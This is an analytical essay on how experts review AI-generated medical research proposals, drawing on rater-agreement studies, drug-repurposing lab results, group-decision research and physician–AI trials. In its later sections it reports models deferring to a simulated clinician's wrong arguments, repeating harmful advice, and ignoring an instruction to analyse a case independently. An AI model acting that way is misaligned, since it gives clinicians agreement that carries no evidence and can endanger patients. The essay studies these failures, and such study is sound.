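About half of the rejected proposals would have passed if a different clinician had reviewed them. Two clinicians would give opposite verdicts on about 31% of all proposals. One of them must be wrong each time, so on average each clinician misjudges at least 15% of the proposals. If either clinician could veto a proposal, the share rejected would rise from 30% to 45%, and much of that increase would depend on who happened to be reviewing.

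A clinician and an engineer look for different faults, so low agreement between them is less of a concern than low agreement between people with similar training who answer the same question. Most of the figures above measure the second kind of agreement.

Even high agreement would not prove a verdict right. The three doctors who rated the cardiotoxicity hypotheses worked on the same study and could have overlooked the same problems.

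Their discussions also show that one critic can prevail without a formal veto. The three doctors gave 30 sets of marks to different parts of the study plans and disagreed on 24. In all 24, the more junior PhD student gave the lowest mark or tied for it, and the group adopted that mark in 20. For experimental design, the professor gave all five plans a 4 or a 5 and the student gave four of them a 2 or a 3, but the group sided with the student every time.

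This is encouraging if the student found real faults and persuaded the others, because then seniority didn't decide the outcome. But the group may have chosen the lowest mark out of caution. The published reasons don't show which happened, and some appear under the wrong plan. The objections listed under a plan for analysing electrocardiograms are about combining genetic, protein and metabolic data, which was the subject of a different plan.

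### More raters and clearer scales

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to average more of them. Yu and colleagues use a standard formula to estimate how much this helps. If r is the correlation between two single ratings, the reliability of an average of k ratings is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling the number of ratings raises reliability from 0.262 to 0.415 for novelty and from 0.123 to 0.219 for feasibility. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the plausible range for feasibility includes zero. If they are accurate, reaching a reliability of 0.8, which researchers often regard as good, would take roughly a dozen raters per idea for novelty and about 30 for feasibility. By the same formula, the harm scores for health summaries would need more than 20 physicians. A dozen raters for each of 100 proposals would mean 1,200 reviews, which is hard to reconcile with using review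 to save effort.

Language models could supply extra ratings cheaply. Yu and colleagues found that the average score from three model judges correlated at 0.36 to 0.38 with the experts' novelty ratings and at 0.33 to 0.38 with their feasibility ratings. Those correlations are roughly what one would expect given how far the experts agreed with each other, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the models are as good as people. Models also have their own biases. In Ke and colleagues' tests, a model judge comparing two equally good hypotheses for novelty would have picked the one it saw first about 69% of the time. Researchers can correct for that by showing each pair in both orders, but averaging scores won't remove an error that all the models share.

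Averaging also works against the reason for bringing in different experts, because it can hide a fault that only one of them notices. If eleven reviewers give a drug proposal a 4, and the twelfth gives it a 1 because the drug can't reach the diseased tissue, the average is still 3.75. Averaging suits questions of degree, such as which of 20 sound proposals looks most promising. When a reviewer reports a specific fault, it makes more sense to ask that reviewer for evidence and check it. A veto based on a stated fact is less affected by low agreement among reviewers, because another specialist can look up the fact without sharing the first reviewer's general impression.

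Another common suggestion is to use anchored scales, which describe what each score means. On the scale Li and colleagues used, a 1 for novelty meant that a hypothesis "replicates known work without new perspective", and a 4 meant that it built on earlier work with a new angle or method. One doctor still gave a hypothesis a 1 while another gave it a 4. The physicians who rated the health summaries also had written criteria but could not agree on justifiability. Agreement might have been even lower without these descriptions, but neither study included a group that worked without them.

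Anchors may work better when they refer to facts that a reviewer can check. With "replicates known work", the reviewer has to decide whether the work is the technique or its use in heart research. "Someone has already tested this drug in this disease" and "people have already taken this drug at the proposed dose" are much less open to interpretation. Researchers could test this by giving the same proposals to two groups of clinicians, one with general anchors and one with factual anchors, and comparing agreement within each group.

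## What laboratory tests showed about the ideas experts chose

Laboratory experiments can test experts' verdicts without relying on more expert opinion. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) gives the fullest record of such tests, from Co-Scientist's work on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML).

Oncologists reviewed 30 of the system's top-ranked drug candidates and chose five to test in the laboratory: binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin, pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. The first three inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second round, experts chose three more candidates from a new list, and one of them, KIRA6, also inhibited the cells.

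The oncologists' published selection criteria focus on mechanism, favouring drugs that act on several disease pathways, such as those behind inflammation and uncontrolled growth, and drugs with laboratory evidence relevant to AML. The criteria don't cover earlier trials, known harms or whether the drug is still sold. The final review took about three hours, so if it covered all 30 candidates, each got an average of about six minutes. The article doesn't describe an engineer helping with the selection, so the results are mainly evidence about clinicians choosing on their own.

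### What a cell-line test measures

A cell line is a population of cells, originally from one person, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Researchers put the cells into wells, add a drug at increasing concentrations and measure how many cells survive. The resulting curve gives the IC50, the concentration at which the drug has half of its full inhibiting effect. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four AML lines.

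Researchers interpret an IC50 by comparing it with the IC50 for healthy cells and with the concentration the drug can reach in a patient at a tolerable dose. A drug that needs 500 nM to work is no use if a tolerable dose produces at most 50 nM in the blood. The team used TK6, a line of immune cells without leukaemia, as the healthy cells. Tests on TK6 can show whether a drug poisons cells in general, but not whether it damages the heart, liver or muscles. The wells also lack the bone marrow that surrounds leukaemia cells in the body and can help them resist treatment. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the experiments a viability check that does not replace animal and clinical studies.

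### Binimetinib and the earlier trial

Binimetinib is a melanoma drug that blocks MEK, part of a chain of signals that prompts cells to grow. Doctors had already tested it in AML in a phase II trial, which looks for early signs that a treatment works, and found that it had limited efficacy on its own. The patients had mutations in RAS genes, which drive the same chain of signals, and their leukaemia had returned or persisted after heavy treatment. The results came out in 2019, so a haematologist who follows AML trials, or anyone who searched for the drug and the disease together, could have raised them.

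Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed binimetinib for different patients, who would receive it as part of their first treatment and without genetic testing. In these patients, the drug might change how the leukaemia responds to standard chemotherapy. This answers part of the objection, because leukaemia that has survived several treatments is harder to treat than a new case. But the trial had selected patients whose mutations act on the pathway that binimetinib blocks, and the new proposal would not select patients this way. The reported cell results also don't test the reply, because the cells were treated with binimetinib alone. A better test would combine it with chemotherapy.

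Elsewhere, the article describes yet another group of patients. When the team gave Co-Scientist a detailed list of clinical considerations, it proposed binimetinib for frail, heavily pretreated patients. Its reason was that the body clears binimetinib by a route that avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal drugs, which limits the use of other AML treatments. This is the kind of practical point clinicians make. However, apart from the mutations, these patients resemble the ones in the disappointing trial. A haematologist reading both passages would want to know which group the team meant, and why the drug should do better in heavily pretreated patients the second time.

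### Cerivastatin's withdrawal

Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, its statin (a type of cholesterol-lowering drug), from sale in 2001 after reports of severe and sometimes fatal muscle breakdown. The main article gives established safety profiles and ready availability as reasons for repurposing drugs, but it doesn't mention the withdrawal. Cerivastatin's established safety profile is a reason for caution, because it includes this muscle damage.

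A clinician or pharmacist who was working in 2001 would probably remember this. An engineer could have found the problem by asking what "approved" meant in the list of 2,300 approved drugs the team searched for repurposing. If the list included every drug a regulator had ever approved, filtering by current marketing status would remove the withdrawn ones before an oncologist spent time on them. The cell test could not have exposed the problem because none of the five cell lines came from muscle.

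Researchers can test cerivastatin in cells without harming anyone or proposing it for patients, and the result could show whether statins affect leukaemia cells at all. If they did, doctors could use a statin that is still on sale. The team tested one of those, pravastatin, and did not find the same inhibition. Doctors also accept worse side effects from a leukaemia drug than from one that lowers cholesterol, so the oncologists may have chosen cerivastatin with its history in mind. A clinician's objection would therefore be a good reason to record the experiment's purpose, but a much weaker reason to cancel it.

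### KIRA6 is not an approved drug

For the second round, the team asked for candidates that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no supporting laboratory evidence. The system received no expert feedback or data from DepMap, a public database on what cancer cells need to survive. Experts then reviewed the list and picked nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide.

KIRA6 is a laboratory compound that no regulator has approved. Researchers use it to block IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope when other proteins fold incorrectly. Gottweis and colleagues define drug repurposing as finding new uses for approved drugs, so KIRA6 doesn't meet their definition. A clinician or an engineer could have discovered this by looking up the name. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, but it removes the proposal's main practical advantage, because a company developing KIRA6 would have to start with toxicology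 studies and a first trial to find a safe dose.

The results also varied widely between cell lines.

| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 nM | 18 times as sensitive |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 nM | 1.25 times as sensitive |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nM | Same |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 nM | About a fifth as sensitive |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 nM | About a tenth as sensitive |

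The article emphasises the 18-fold difference in KG-1a, which could mean that some dose would kill leukaemia cells but spare healthy ones. In HL-60 and MOLM-13, though, a dose high enough to work would do more harm to the control cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that blocking IRE1α may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemias such as KG-1a. A haematologist could estimate how many patients have this kind of leukaemia. An engineer would point out that four lines are too few to show which feature matters, since KG-1a differs from the others in more than one way.

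The choice of cell line may also have affected which candidates failed. The article reports results for nanvuranlat and leflunomide only in MOLM-13, where both had limited effect. MOLM-13 was also the line least sensitive to KIRA6, which would have looked unpromising if the team had tested it only there. Results for drug combinations also varied by cell line. The team tested seven combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects, but in KG-1a, the drugs in some combinations interfered with each other.

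KIRA6 may not work by blocking IRE1α. In *Stress-induced inflammation evoked by immunogenic cell death*, KIRA6 still suppressed an inflammatory signal after researchers removed IRE1α from cancer cells. *The IRE1α Inhibitor KIRA6 Blocks Leukotriene Biosynthesis in Human Phagocytes* reports a similar result in immune cells, where a different IRE1α blocker had no such effect. However, *IRE1α Is a Therapeutic Target for Cystic Fibrosis Airway Inflammation* describes KIRA6 as a potent IRE1α inhibitor and cites evidence that it affects another protein, KIT, only at far higher concentrations.

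The dose may reconcile these findings. The experiment on cancer cells without IRE1α used 1,000 nM of KIRA6, which is 100 times its IC50 in KG-1a but close to its IC50 in HL-60. Effects on other proteins could therefore explain the weaker results but contribute little to the strongest one. To test this, the team could remove IRE1α from KG-1a cells and see whether KIRA6 still killed them. A chemist or cell biologist is more likely to suggest that experiment than a practising oncologist or a software engineer, so some proposals need a third kind of expert.

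### A human comparison in liver fibrosis

The leukaemia work did not compare the AI's suggestions with drugs that people chose without AI. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison between AI and human choices. The team wanted to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, by acting on proteins that control which genes are active. Co-Scientist proposed three targets (HDAC, DNMT1 and BRD4). Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher who helped to conceive the study, read the literature and chose two others. He chose EZH2 because blocking it had reduced scarring in two kinds of mouse experiment. His other choice, SMARCA2/4, interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers.

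The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human stem cells. A protein called TGFβ makes the organoids scar. The scar-producing cells glow, so the team could measure scarring over time, and a stain for cell nuclei showed whether a drug was killing the tissue.

Drugs against HDAC and BRD4 blocked the scarring at doses that were not toxic to the organoids. The drug against DNMT1 failed and was toxic. Both drugs against Peltz's targets also failed.

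Two of the AI system's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the system chooses better. If exactly two of the five targets worked and the five had been divided at random, the system would have received both working targets 30% of the time. The team also tested only one drug against each of Peltz's targets, and one drug's failure doesn't prove that its target was a bad idea. BRD4 was tested with three drugs, although all three worked. The EZH2 result also conflicts with the earlier mouse experiments, and nobody knows whether mice or organoids better predict how patients would respond to drugs against this target.

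The HDAC drug was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier studies in which it reduced liver scarring in rodents. As with the retinal drugs, how new the idea seems depends on how narrowly one describes it.

A liver specialist would probably have asked about timing. The researchers added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they measured whether the drug prevented scarring. Many patients already have scarring when they see a doctor, and a drug that prevents it may not reverse it. The organoids also contain no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Vorinostat can lower the number of platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding, and people with advanced liver disease often have too few already.

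An engineer or statistician might have questioned the explanation of how vorinostat works. The drug reduced the changes TGFβ causes in DNA packaging by 91%, and Guan and colleagues take this as a likely reason for its effect on scarring. But three comparison drugs with other kinds of target reduced the same changes by 84% to 100%, so the packaging may stay normal in any organoid that doesn't scar. The BRD4 drug fits the explanation less well, since it blocked scarring but reduced the changes by only 43%.

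### How new ripasudil was

Robin's developers followed their system's ranking more closely than the oncologists did, but only one of their first five candidates worked, compared with three of the oncologists' five. The diseases and tests were too different for this to show that the oncologists chose better.

Ghareeb and colleagues claim that Robin was the first to propose drugs of ripasudil's type for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on the clearing of debris. They acknowledge that others had already suggested such drugs for the wet form of the disease and for related conditions. Y-27632, which blocks the same enzyme, was also already known to have this effect. Only the connection between those two facts was new, which supports Elemento's criticism about recombined knowledge.

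A connection like that can still be valuable if nobody had made it. But an eye specialist who knew the work on Y-27632 would have expected ripasudil to succeed in a dish, so its success is little evidence that Robin can find ideas specialists would miss. The specialist would have doubted whether the drug reaches the back of the eye and whether it helps patients see, and the experiment tested neither. According to Nature Asia, Robin also suggested follow-up studies that pointed to possible new drug targets. If those targets are unfamiliar to specialists, testing them would be a harder and more informative trial of the system.

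### Scores before and after the work was done

The clearest comparison of reviewers' first impressions with later results comes from computer science. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in language processing, randomly assigning them ideas from experts or from a language model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, and the team compared these scores with those the same ideas had received before they were carried out.

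*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Judging from the written proposals, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ones, by 6.00 to 4.83. Once they had real results, they rated the AI ideas lower, by 4.13 to 4.78, though that difference was not statistically significant. Stricter reviewing would not easily explain the reversal, because the human ideas' score barely changed. Reviewers seem to have overestimated the AI ideas in particular, possibly because a language model can make a weak plan sound complete, and the weakness appears only when someone tries to follow it.

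Medical proposals might not show the same drop. A language-processing project can succeed or fail on a computer within weeks or months, while a drug idea may pass its first cell test and fail years later. The language models in the experiment are also older than the ones that now propose research. Still, the reviewers were experts in the relevant technical field, and their scores on paper were a poor guide to which group of ideas would work better. An engineer reviewing a medical proposal has a similar task, and would probably judge it better after seeing a small working version than after reading a more detailed plan.

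### The proposals nobody tested

In the first leukaemia round, the oncologists chose five of the 30 candidates for laboratory testing. They may have considered many of the others reasonable but had room for only five. Because the other 25 were never tested, nobody can tell how many good drugs the oncologists passed over.

The published results don't show whether the oncologists chose better than chance, because the other 25 candidates were not tested. If 60% of those would also have inhibited the cells, the same proportion as among the five the oncologists chose, then they left out 15 drugs that worked, and a random choice would have done as well. If only 10% would have worked, they left out two or three. Five drugs chosen at random from all 30 would then have had a hit rate of about 18%, so the oncologists' judgement more than tripled it. Even the 60% is very uncertain, because three successes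 in five tests could easily come from a true success rate as low as 15% or as high as 95%.

The results also don't separate the experts' contribution from the AI system's. Many drugs will kill cells in a dish if the dose is high enough, so drugs that nobody had any reason to choose might have succeeded too. Testing a few approved drugs picked at random would have shown how easy the test was to pass. The liver study improves on this by including the investigator's own choices, but it too lacks results for ideas that the experts turned down.

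Both *Nature* teams stress that a scientist stays involved throughout. That involvement counts as a working safeguard only if someone shows that the proposals scientists stop are worse than the ones they let through.

### An experiment that would count false rejections

Cell tests are cheap enough to make this possible. To finish the first leukaemia round, the team would have to test 25 more drugs in five cell lines. With three repeats each, that comes to 375 dose curves. A larger experiment could compare different kinds of review:

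1. An AI system proposes 100 drugs for one disease. Before any testing starts, the researchers choose the cell test and decide what result will count as a success.
2. Several clinicians, several pairs of clinicians and several clinician–engineer pairs each review all 100 proposals. They pass or reject each one and write down why.
3. Laboratory staff who don't know the verdicts test all 100 drugs.
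4. The researchers count how many successful drugs each arrangement rejected and how many failures it passed.

The same laboratory results would work for every arrangement, so adding reviewers would require only their time. Using several pairs matters because clinicians' verdicts can differ a great deal, as the rating studies showed.

If 100 tests are too many, the laboratory could test every drug the reviewers pass and a random sample of those they reject. For example, suppose a pair passes 30 drugs, of which 12 work, and rejects 70. If the laboratory tests 20 of the rejected drugs and finds that two work, the estimated number of false rejections is 70 × 2 ÷ 20 = 7, which means the pair has lost about 7 of 19 working drugs, or 37%. But with a sample of only 20, the true number of false rejections could be from 2 to 20, which would put the loss between 14% and 63%. To compare two review arrangements,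 a team would need to test most of the rejected drugs.

A fair count of reviewers' mistakes depends on their written reasons. Cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells, so a clinician who had rejected it because of muscle damage would appear to have been wrong. A cell test can show that a reviewer was wrong to predict no effect on the cells, but it can't settle an objection about harm or about whether the drug reaches the diseased tissue. That would require comparing the dose that works in cells with the doses people have tolerated, or measuring how much of the drug reaches an animal's tissue. Researchers should never give patients a drug that reviewers rejected as unsafe just to check whether the reviewers were right.

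An engineer's objections are often easier to check. If an engineer rejects a finding because the code treats blank cells as zeros, someone can correct the code and rerun the analysis. If the finding still holds, and also holds in a second set of patients, the engineer was probably wrong to reject it.

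## Experiments on how specialists share knowledge and respond to AI

Psychologists have studied for four decades what happens when each member of a group knows something the others don't. Most of their experiments use students and hypothetical decisions, and the medical ones are about diagnosis. None of the experiments below had people review research proposals, so they are only indirect evidence about clinician–engineer pairs.

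Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student president. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts were neutral, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw everything. In some groups, every member read the complete profiles. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. The group still had all eight good points between them, but members had to share what they knew for A to look best. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile.

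Of the 18 groups with complete profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided facts. Discussion didn't help the groups with divided facts, even though the instructions had warned them that other members might have different information. About 23% of their members preferred A before the discussion and about 19% afterwards. All seven of these groups that chose A had at least two members who favoured him from the start.

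Part of the explanation is simple counting. The more people know a fact, the more likely it is that one of them will bring it up. If n members know a fact, and each has a chance p of mentioning it:

chance that the fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know (p = 0.3), a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. In a pair, a fact that both know comes up 51% of the time, so private facts are still at a disadvantage, but a smaller one. Stasser and Titus also argue that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

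In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, the quality of a group's decision correlated at 0.56 with how fully members pooled their private facts, but only at 0.25 with how much of the discussion was about those facts. This suggests that mentioning every fact matters more than discussing a few at length, although a correlation can't prove it. Meeting online seems to do no harm. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, Lu and colleagues found that online teams shared private facts and reached decisions as well as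 face-to-face teams did.

Medical teams also have difficulty pooling what each member knows. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), the members of 24 teams, each made up of a resident, an intern and a medical student, watched different recordings of an actor playing a patient. The teams misdiagnosed more cases when each crucial fact appeared in only one member's recording. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) reports a similar experiment with teams of three physicians, in which mentioning facts that only one member had seen improved the diagnosis, but mentioning facts that all three had seen did not.

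### A side effect and a label

Suppose an AI system searches hospital records and proposes an old drug as a treatment for kidney disease because patients who take it seem to lose kidney function more slowly. The clinician knows that the drug causes muscle loss, and the engineer knows that the "stable kidneys" label in the data came from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Creatinine comes from muscle, so the drug may only be lowering patients' creatinine by reducing their muscle, even while their kidneys are failing.

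Neither fact alone would obviously be enough to reject the proposal. Doctors accept many side effects, and creatinine is a standard measure of kidney function. Everything in the write-up, which both reviewers have read, supports the drug. This is a hidden profile, and if the pair behaved like the students, they would spend most of the meeting discussing the write-up.

Unlike the students, who didn't know which of their facts were private, a clinician in a real pair can guess that an engineer doesn't know a drug's side effects. But it can be harder for the clinician to see which facts matter. Any student could see that a good point counted in a candidate's favour, whereas this clinician has no reason to mention muscle loss until the engineer mentions creatinine. An expert can therefore leave out something important without meaning to. The engineer could help prevent this by first explaining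 where each label came from, so that the clinician can ask what else might change it.

### What helped groups share their facts

Groups do better when members keep their preferences to themselves at first. In one experiment in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010), some groups exchanged facts before preferences and others did the reverse. Nicholson and colleagues give the success rates as 40% for the groups that started with facts and 7% for those that started with preferences. People who had heard the others' preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed. Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society that 90% of group discussions begin with members saying what they prefer.

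All of Stasser and Titus's students wrote down a verdict in private before meeting, and most groups with divided facts still chose the wrong candidate, so private verdicts alone are not enough. Having a preference seems to be part of the problem. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people a record of a discussion in which every fact had come out, and the participants still hardly ever found the best option. These results favour having the two reviewers list facts and objections separately, then go through both lists before either reveals a verdict.

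Nicholson and colleagues review other remedies. Groups shared more and decided better when members knew who held which information, when they had to rank all the options, or when a minority dissented. A clinician and an engineer already partly meet the first condition, because their job titles show roughly what each knows. In Nicholson and colleagues' own experiments, groups also shared facts better and made better decisions when they imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong and listed possible reasons. A pair could do the same by imagining that a trial of the proposed drug had failed.

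Staged disagreement has had mixed results. When researchers told each group member to argue for a different candidate, members shared more private facts but made no better decisions. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that appointing a devil's advocate led to better decisions but also to more personal conflict.

Motivation alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with money at stake still chose the worse option most of the time. Nicholson and colleagues report that making groups answer to an outside audience didn't help either. Simply telling a laboratory's reviewers that their decision matters is therefore unlikely to help much.

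### Whether the clinician or the AI should go first

Reviewers who also consult an AI system can see its opinion before or after forming their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians, who diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, showed the AI their answers, and could then revise them. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. Graders who didn't know where each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

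| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score without AI comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later saw the AI's assessment, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. That can't explain the higher score of the physicians who saw the AI first, since they had no earlier answer to revise.

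Overall scores didn't differ clearly between the two orders, but the trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference and could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. In the version of *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* published in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues say the results suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

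Neither group of physicians outscored the AI, which scored 90% according to the abstract (apparently the median). A physician who copied the AI's leading answers would have done about as well as the average participant, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians' own reasoning added anything.

The trial also gives a rough measure of over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's assessment, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Yet nearly all participants in both groups (96% and 97%) said the AI had made them more confident in their diagnoses. A reviewer's greater confidence after consulting an AI system is therefore poor evidence that the review has improved.

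An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from giving physicians the ordinary version of the model. Everett and colleagues credit the difference to their collaborative design, which may be right, but experience with AI could also have played a part. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in theirs.

### How a clinician's opinion changes the AI's

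Order had a much clearer effect on the AI. Its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases where it had seen the physician's answers, compared with 3% in a sample of cases where it hadn't. Its instructions were to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but it evidently didn't.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect on 21 versions of eight models. They ran each of 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 20 times. The models received a case alone, with notes from a simulated expert, or with notes from a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps.

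On average, the expert's notes raised the share of runs in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points. The gain is hard to interpret because the expert's notes contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve just by copying it. The loss from the misleading notes varied greatly between models. GPT-4o, which proposed the cardiotoxicity hypotheses, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

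The models also repeated harmful advice, including an average of 32.1% of the steps that physicians had rated as potentially fatal. A step counted as repeated if it appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. This figure probably overstates the influence of the notes, because it seems to include steps that a model would have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps rose by only about half a percentage point after it received the notes, yet its high-reasoning version was still counted as repeating 31.1% of the severe ones.

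Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o gave way every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence of who was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering accepted 26% to 28% of the correct arguments and 6% to 7% of the wrong ones. They were about four times as likely to agree when the clinician was right, but they rejected most of the correct arguments.

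Giving reasons for a wrong argument made it more persuasive to one model and less persuasive to another. Reasons raised the argument's success rate from 16.5% to 45.7% with GPT-5 without extra reasoning, but lowered it from 73.9% to 42.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team would have to test its own model to know how it responds, especially since newer models have replaced these two.

Three precautions have some support from these diagnostic experiments:

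- *Get the AI's assessment before showing it the reviewers' notes.* Everett and colleagues suspect that physicians also lean towards an AI opinion they have seen first, as an earlier radiology study found. A team can guard against both effects by having the reviewers write their notes while the AI works separately.
- *Tell the AI when a view is uncertain.* Misleading notes cut GPT-5's rate of listing the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding a statement that the clinician wasn't confident recovered the loss without removing the benefit of expert notes. It didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.
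- *Run the AI several times and keep the advice that recurs.* Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal ones from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

The third precaution works better for treatment advice than for reviewing proposals. It would discard a correct objection that appeared in only two of 20 runs, even though a person could check that objection in minutes. Repetition also fails to remove errors that every run shares, as happened with the missing eyes in the Moorfields data.

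### Good advice that physicians left out

Clinicians can also go wrong by ignoring an AI system when it is right. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan scores higher for including appropriate actions and lower for including inappropriate ones, especially those that could do more harm.

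Between 2.9% and 24.6% of the leading models' answers could have caused severe harm, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out an important test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases.

The 2026 version reports a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models alone. When physicians used the AI, they hardly discussed the cases with it, sending an average of 1.8 messages.

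The transcripts show that one reason for the gap was that physicians often left appropriate actions suggested by GPT-5.4 out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own ideas, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the model's advice, so the physicians were contributing something the model had missed. On the benchmark, models also did better when reviewing another model's work than their own, by an average of 2.6 points, which is mild support for using different models in a simulated pair.

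The score may exaggerate how much the physicians missed. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might consider too obvious to write down. The automatic grader also tended to count an action as missing if the plan only implied it, though this applied to the models too.

In both trials, the AI was usually right, so following it more closely would usually have raised a physician's score. Such a test can hide over-reliance, which does the most damage when the advice is wrong. The trials therefore don't show that reviewers of research proposals should simply trust AI more. A review pair's job is to catch the proposals that are wrong, and these could be a large share of the total. A test with planted flaws would measure over-reliance only if each flawed proposal came with a persuasive AI assessment in its favour.

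NOHARM suggests a change to the review form, which could list each objection the AI raises and ask reviewers to accept or reject it, so that they don't overlook any. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues didn't test such a form, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### What a reviewer adds when the AI knows more

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that the company published that month in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians when both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

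A rough calculation shows how little room this leaves for a physician who wants to overrule the system. Assume that the physician's errors on the very hard cases are independent of the system's:

- chance that only the physician is right = 0.36 × 0.17 ≈ 6%
- chance that only the system is right = 0.83 × 0.64 ≈ 53%

A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would lose almost nine correct diagnoses for each one gained. Even someone who always knew whether to believe the physician or the system would raise accuracy only from 83% to 89%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for physicians too. A specialist in the relevant disease would do better than a generalist, but the study didn't compare them.

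Judging whether an idea is worth studying is a different task from diagnosis. A diagnostic case has an answer, and the simulation supplies the result of any test the system requests. The decisive test of a research proposal is often the experiment that reviewers are deciding whether to run. Reviewers also have to decide whether the answer would change anyone's treatment and whether the possible benefit justifies the risk to participants. None of these trials measured whether AI or people judge research proposals better.

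The earlier evidence also doesn't show that clinicians are especially good at judging research. The physicians who rated AI-written health summaries agreed poorly with one another about harm, and nobody tested most of the leukaemia drugs that the oncologists passed over. We can't assume that people judge research better than the AI just because the AI's advantage is in diagnosis.

The stronger argument for human reviewers is that they can supply facts nobody has written down. Even an AI system that outperforms every doctor on published cases can't look these up. In the kidney example, the engineer may know where the labels came from only because a colleague explained it. This advantage will shrink as AI systems gain access to more hospital records and ask staff more questions.

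Reviewers can also notice when a system has failed to use a fact it could probably state if asked, such as cerivastatin's withdrawal. But another AI system could look for such gaps, so this is a weaker reason to require a human reviewer.

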